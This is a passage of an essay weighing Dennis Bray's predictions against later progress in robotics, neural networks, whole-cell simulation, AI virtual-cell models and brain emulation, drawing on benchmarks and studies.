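Progress since then has been uneven, and very fast in recent months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. The best system still falls short of that threshold on more than half the tasks. Robots are also still slow, which matters much more for returning a serve than for loading a dishwasher.

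Robots are further along in factory work. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a Google DeepMind model, and in a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. But factory work is repetitive, while a cook working from scratch has to deal with unfamiliar ingredients and several pans at once. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, which covered an earlier version of the model, machines were still far from tidying a room as easily as a person does.

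Bray expected machines that could do several things at once to take longer than machines that could play tennis, and he seems to have had the order wrong. He imagined specialised machines that engineers would struggle to combine, but the most capable systems turned out to be general ones, and some now control robots even though that isn't their main purpose. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave the language model GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version was remarkably good. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

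Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a more systematic test. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes.

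This is evidence of breadth, but Bray asked for walking, talking, recognising faces and finding primes *at the same time*, which is a slightly different requirement. Part of it is easy, because a robot can search for primes on a spare processor while it does something else. Walking across a cluttered room while holding a sensible conversation about what is in it is harder, and given a success rate of 61% in simulation, the walking still seems to be the difficult half.

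None of these systems needed hardware that resembles a cell, which counts against Bray's suggestion that flexible behaviour might require it. The evidence against his suggestion about natural selection is almost as strong. AI models do compete in a sense, and nine of the ten best systems in Playground's ranking are less than three months old. But people choose the winners and build the successors, and no model has had to survive and reproduce by its own efforts. If Bray meant that machines would lack drives of their own without natural selection, test scores cannot show whether he was right.

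A machine's abilities cannot settle Bray's exception for sentience either, since it might prove theorems and load dishwashers without any awareness, or have some awareness and be unable to do either task. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) examines ten possibly essential features of consciousness and several competing theories of it. Without agreement on those, nobody can say whether engineers have built sentience into a machine, or how they could do so on purpose.

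### What he thought of neural networks

The systems that came closest to fulfilling Bray's forecast are all neural networks, a technology he did not rate highly. In *Wetware* he acknowledged that such networks could recognise restricted sets of patterns better than people can, but he called what they do "the tapping of a tin drum" compared with the "symphony orchestra of natural environments". The blog post *Dennis Bray's "Wetware"* quotes the passage.

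An artificial neuron is a very simple thing. It multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce a cost function, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. Bray thought the general idea was "undoubtedly correct", and that webs of adjustable elements almost certainly exist throughout the brain and inside single cells. But he doubted that anyone could point to a circuit in a brain that works like a standard artificial network. Real neurons change constantly with use, and each is unique in some respect. Biologists also rarely know all of a circuit's inputs and outputs, what its cost function might be, or what rules change its connections.

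The success of neural networks shows that Bray's tin drum comparison was wrong about what they can do. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and handled a wide range of patterns. Bray could not have known this in 2009, but his own rule against declaring any function permanently out of reach should have made him more careful about the technology too.

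The success of artificial networks does not refute what Bray said about biology. In Quanta Magazine's *AI is nothing like a brain and that’s OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb still holds that nervous systems are nothing like artificial networks. If anything, that success supports Bray's separation of the two questions, since machines came to match people at many tasks while remaining unlike brains.

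Antikythera counters that mathematicians have proved that a large enough network of simple units can approximate a network of complex, realistic neurons. Researchers have also found more biologically plausible versions of the usual training method, and some evidence of similar rules in the brain. The theorem is a good reply to the claim that simple units can never do what real neurons do. It does not answer Bray's point about resemblance well, because two systems can give the same outputs by different means, and the theorem does not specify how many units it would take to imitate a brain or how to find their weights.

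### Hassabis's alternative

On the same Saturday as Bray's talk, Demis Hassabis proposed a way of using the brain without copying it. According to a profile carried by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, he hesitated mid-sentence before saying "AGI". He had explained the plan two days earlier in an interview, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses, such as those that take it from seeing images to having an abstract concept like "city", and then write them in whatever form suited silicon. He was not interested in how neurons, synapses or particular chemicals carry them out. His model was HMAX, an object-recognition program that Tomaso Poggio of MIT had based on the visual system.

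Hassabis and Bray agreed about simulating brain tissue. Hassabis thought AGI was "at least 50 years away" by that route. They also agreed that engineers could learn from the brain, which Bray gave as a reason to keep studying it. But Bray suspected that brain simulations leave out something important in the chemistry of cells, while Hassabis was looking for procedures that would work equally well without the chemistry.

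A machine can share a procedure with a living thing while differing from it in every physical part, as the microrobot that finds warmth does with *E. coli*. Bray's two questions barely address this kind of similarity, which goes beyond similar results but is not the physical similarity that his structural question concerns.

It is less clear how much the brain's algorithms contributed to what followed. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind that year, and in June 2026 he told an audience at Stanford that the broad arcs of the plan had gone "unbelievably well" (McDowell, 2026). But Lee attributes GPT-3's breadth to its size, more than 100 times that of its predecessor, and to the amount of text it was trained on, neither of which came from neuroscience.

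## Can a cell or a brain be copied in a computer?

In his 2011 essay, Bray wrote that he expected machines to match people at intellectual tasks, but that anyone trying to reproduce a working human brain was "still in the dark ages". He gave fuller reasons in his 2012 chapter. He saw "no realistic prospect" of ever reverse-engineering the brain in the strict sense of taking it apart into all its essential components and putting them back together, as one might with a radio. He thought brains were too "idiosyncratic and historical" to rebuild, though he didn't think they contained anything beyond physics and chemistry.

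### Bray's objections

A single synapse contains many hundreds of kinds of protein. The cell keeps making and destroying them, and the synapse grows or shrinks as the animal learns. Bray asked how anyone could represent this with "a few lines of code". A model would also need to include glial cells (the main brain cells besides neurons), hormones and blood flow.

Modellers also didn't know how the neurons were wired together. Bray's example was the olfactory bulb, which handles smell and is unusually orderly. In rodents, about 40,000 neurons with the same receptor send their fibres to one small knot of tissue, where they connect to two main types of cell. Even there, nobody had a synapse-by-synapse diagram, so modellers assigned connections by probability. This method may miss a lot of detail. In a 2011 study of the mouse auditory cortex, synapses on the same neuron responded to different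 sound frequencies, in no obvious order.

The brain's wiring also keeps changing, and it takes shape over years as chemical signals guide growing nerve fibres to their targets and experience prunes the connections. Bray knew of no proposal for putting a silicon device through the same process. In August 2010, PZ Myers raised a similar objection to Kurzweil's argument that the size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. Myers replied that a genome does not describe a brain, which forms only through development.

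Bray used IBM's 2009 "cat brain" to show what happens when modellers leave all this out. The simulation had 10⁹ neurons and 10¹³ synapses, comparable to a cat's brain. But each synapse was a single fixed function, and the program assigned the connections by probability and never changed them. Bray judged the result less effective than an electric kettle, since it could not smell food or tell day from night. That test is a little unfair because the simulation had no senses, as Sejnowski had noted. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the simple neurons were to blame.

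Bray opened the chapter with an objection from the Summit's audience. After Sejnowski's presentation, a young man lying on a gurney came to the microphone with his wife's help. He said that ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, arises from faults in the release of glutamate, the process Sejnowski had modelled. He asked why ALS was still incurable if scientists understood these cells so well. Bray thought the question was fair and asked the same about schizophrenia, Huntington's and Alzheimer's.

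### Koene's reply

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on whole brain emulation, replied to Bray in the same book. Whole brain emulation means using measurements of a particular brain to run a copy of it on a computer.

Koene answered the ALS question by separating copying from repair. Engineers can design integrated circuits, but they replace a faulty chip rather than mend it. Koene thought that collecting data about a system was easier than building a working copy from the data, and that repairing the original was harder still. Reverse engineering requires only the first two.

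This is a good answer to the question as the man put it, but it leaves a version of the question open. A complete copy of a motor neuron should be able to get ALS. The disease develops over months or years through processes inside the cell, and a model made only of electrical signals leaves those processes out. Whether this matters depends on what the copy is for, since someone who wants to preserve a healthy mind might not need the copy to be capable of getting ALS.

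Koene also thought Bray's arguments showed how hard it is to understand the brain's overall strategy well enough to build a new system on the same principles. Copying a particular piece of tissue requires good measurements instead, and in 2011 two teams reconstructed detailed circuits in the retina and the visual cortex. The distinction between copying and understanding weakens Bray's argument about development, because a scan of an adult brain would already contain the results of its years of development. IBM's team could not use these results because it assembled a generic brain from statistics.

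Finally, Koene denied that anyone insists on representing a synapse with a line of code. A modeller would more likely divide each neuron into compartments and treat each compartment as a small electric circuit, using equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley devised for the nerve membrane:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − Σ *g*<sub>i</sub>(*V* − *E*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the current from synapses and neighbouring compartments. For each type of ion, *g*<sub>i</sub> measures how easily the ion passes through its channels, and *E*<sub>i</sub> is the voltage at which the ion's net flow stops. Some of the *g*<sub>i</sub> depend on *V*, which produces the electrical spike.

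The model can then leave out the underlying chemistry, as long as it includes the chemistry's effects on the neuron's output. Bray had asked about microRNAs, small molecules that regulate how much of a protein a cell makes. Koene suggested that if microRNAs switch neurons between modes, a modeller could represent the switch with a single bit. He claimed that a model with the right input and output for every neuron would capture everything the neurons are responsible for, including the sense of dignity that Bray had found missing in Watson.

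### How much chemistry does a model need?

The two men differ on how much molecular detail affects behaviour. One can write a neuron's output as

*y*(*t*) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *s*(*t*))

where *x* is its input and *s* its internal state, which its chemistry changes over anything from seconds to years. Koene's one-bit flag is a very small *s*. Bray suspected that *s* has many components, which change by rules that nobody knows. An experimenter who records a neuron for ten minutes may learn *f* quite well while *s* hardly moves, and still have no idea how the neuron will behave next month. Koene's claim is therefore most plausible for reflexes and least plausible for memory.

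Bacterial chemotaxis gives Koene some support, because one number, the average methylation of the receptors, is enough to predict a cell's average response. But in a 2015 article on the limits of computational biology, Bray argued that even *E. coli* chemotaxis depends on molecular fine-tuning that nobody could yet resolve or reproduce on a computer, and that this uncertainty is greater in animals.

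An experiment could settle whether a faithful emulation of a small animal needs to include its chemistry. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, write that a "central, unresolved question" is which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They propose a "detail-first" strategy: record the activity, map the wiring and identify the molecules in the same individual worm, fish larva or fly. Researchers could then build one model with the chemistry and one without, and compare their predictions for behaviour that neither model had been fitted to, including what the animal does when researchers switch off chosen neurons. The test would have to run long enough for the animal to learn something, or it would favour Koene's view from the start. Researchers don't yet have the data for this test, because few datasets combine wiring and activity from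 one individual, and those that do often don't identify the molecules.

### Simulating the simplest cells

Two years after the Summit, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues published a model of an entire bacterium in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (2012). They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite with only 525 genes, and divided its workings into 28 processes, such as metabolism and DNA replication, each with its own kind of mathematics. The program ran the processes separately for one second of simulated time, combined their effects on the cell, and repeated this until the cell divided. The model used over 1,900 measured parameters from more than 900 publications.

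The team deleted each gene in turn and checked whether the simulated cell could still grow and divide. The results agreed with experiment 79% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the experiment used for comparison had found 382 of the 482 protein-coding genes essential. Guessing "essential" every time would be right for about 79% of those genes. The model still did better than chance, and it also helped explain the results, for example by showing which component the cell would run out of.

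The model's errors were more useful. The team measured the growth of 12 mutant strains, and a third of the results disagreed with the model. In one case, the bacterium survived without an enzyme that was essential in the model. A search of the genome found another enzyme that could probably do the same job slowly. In two other cases, correcting the mismatch gave new estimates of how fast particular enzymes work, and these agreed with measurements from related species. Sejnowski had told the Summit that researchers would learn from incomplete models what was missing, as they did here.

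The model was missing a lot. The processes it included used only 44.3% of the energy that a growing cell produces, and much of its data came from other organisms.

Later modellers turned to JCVI-syn3A, a living bacterium whose genome the J. Craig Venter Institute had cut down to 493 genes. Kate Adamala, who later helped to build SpudCell, told Quanta Magazine (2022) that earlier attempts to model whole cells had fallen short because it is hard to build a model without knowing "what Lego bricks go into it". *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, which presented an early model of JCVI-syn3A, left the functions of 30 essential genes unclear, so even this simplified cell was not fully understood.

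In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026), Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated this cell in space and time through a complete cycle of growth and division. The model matched the measured doubling time, the lifetimes of RNA messages and the number of ribosomes. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one, which takes about 105 minutes. Each run took six days on two graphics processors, about 80 times as long as the real cycle.

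This is a much better copy of a cell than Bray could have cited in 2010. But the team repeatedly checked the simulation against experiments and refined it, and used imaging data to constrain the simulated growth, so the result was not a blind prediction. The model also averages over the motions of individual molecules instead of following every atom. If it still reproduces division correctly, much of the atomic detail cannot matter for division, as Koene would expect. Simulating an ordinary bacterium would be harder. *E. coli* has over 4,000 genes and many more ways of responding to its surroundings than a cell stripped down to survive in a laboratory.

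### AI "virtual cells"

Several organisations now train AI models on measurements from large numbers of cells, instead of writing down the reactions, and call the result a virtual cell. Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) describes work by the company GenBio AI and by Biohub, an institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE hails AI cell model capable of simulating responses to drugs* that GenBio has since announced AIDO Cell, which it calls a general-purpose simulator for cell biology. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'* that in November the Arc Institute announced the latest winners of a yearly virtual cell competition.

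The usual test is narrower than the name suggests. It checks whether a model can predict how the activity of a cell's other genes changes when an experimenter switches one gene on or off, or adds a drug.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven AI models this way in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They used data from leukaemia cells in which experimenters had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other half. They compared these predictions with a simple sum, in which the effect of raising genes A and B together is the effect of A plus the effect of B. All seven models had larger errors than the sum.

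Addition can never predict an effect that two genes have only in combination. The AI models should have done better here, but they were no better at finding such interactions than a method that always predicted no change. The data came only from cancer cells, which limits the result somewhat.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, tested six models and three simple baselines on unfamiliar cells, genes and drugs. For cells from new donors, all nine had correlations above 0.9 between predicted and actual changes. Yet the 50 genes each model predicted would respond most overlapped with the correct 50 by only about 35%. With new drugs, two of the nine got the direction of change right about 81% of the time but predicted changes less than 30% as large as the real ones. A good overall correlation is not much help to a biologist looking for a drug's side effects, who needs to know which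 specific genes respond.

The AI models do better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks, and a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out". AIDO Cell came out after Mao and colleagues' benchmark, so its results don't cover that model.

Even a perfect virtual cell of this kind would not be a copy in Bray's sense. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes. A model that predicts gene activity from past examples is a simulation, so its success would answer the functional question about cells but not the structural one.

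### Copying brains

At a TED conference in 2009, Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years, but none had been built by the end of 2019. The best-known result of his Blue Brain project, from 2015, was a digital reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, with wiring that the team had largely inferred from rules. The Human Brain Project, a European programme that grew out of his plans, ran from 2013 to 2023, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Both projects produced useful data and software, but neither simulated a whole human brain in biological detail, so Bray was right about Markram's promise.

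Brain mapping has gone much better. Researchers now have complete connectomes, or maps of a brain's neurons and their connections, for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The table combines the assessment by Zanichelli and colleagues with neuron counts from the online edition, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by late 2025 | What models reproduce |
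|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | All | Basic behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | Neural responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
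| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, about a millionth of the brain | Very little; large simulations tested feasibility |

The best evidence for Koene so far is a simulation of the whole fly brain, described in a LessWrong post, *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*. It uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. These neurons are nearly as crude as the ones Bray mocked in IBM's cat brain, but with a real animal's wiring, the simulation correctly predicted which neurons respond during feeding. IBM's worst omission may therefore have been the wiring rather than the chemistry. However, the model has no body, and feeding and grooming are short, largely innate behaviours that hardly require a neuron's internal state to change.

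Evidence from the worm supports Bray's view. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of its only about 300 neurons since 1986, yet nobody has faithfully emulated it. The diagram does not show how strong each connection is or what the many signalling molecules do, and researchers have recorded the activity of only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

In mammals, even the wiring is mostly unknown. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls such a map "something long thought impossible", though the institute helped lead the work. In the human sample, people have fully checked 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells.

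The main barrier to emulating a brain is a lack of experimental data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of work by Zanichelli and colleagues. Bray argued much the same at the Summit. Computing power has become a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one graphics processor can already do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain in real time, though it has less than a third of the necessary memory.

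But the supply of data is also growing exponentially, which Bray did not allow for. The amount of neural activity that researchers can record at once has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, halving about every five years. The summary projects $1 by 2030, which would require the cost to halve every nine months. At that price, a human connectome would cost about $86 billion. Most of the expense is proofreading, in which people correct the computer's tracing of neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and $7–21 billion to proofread the result. AI has since made proofreading much cheaper.

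Recording a brain's activity is more limited than imaging its structure. Researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain, but they have to record activity in a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings in mammals to have limited coverage for the foreseeable future. Anyone copying a mammal's brain would therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their shape, connections and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably, even in small animals.
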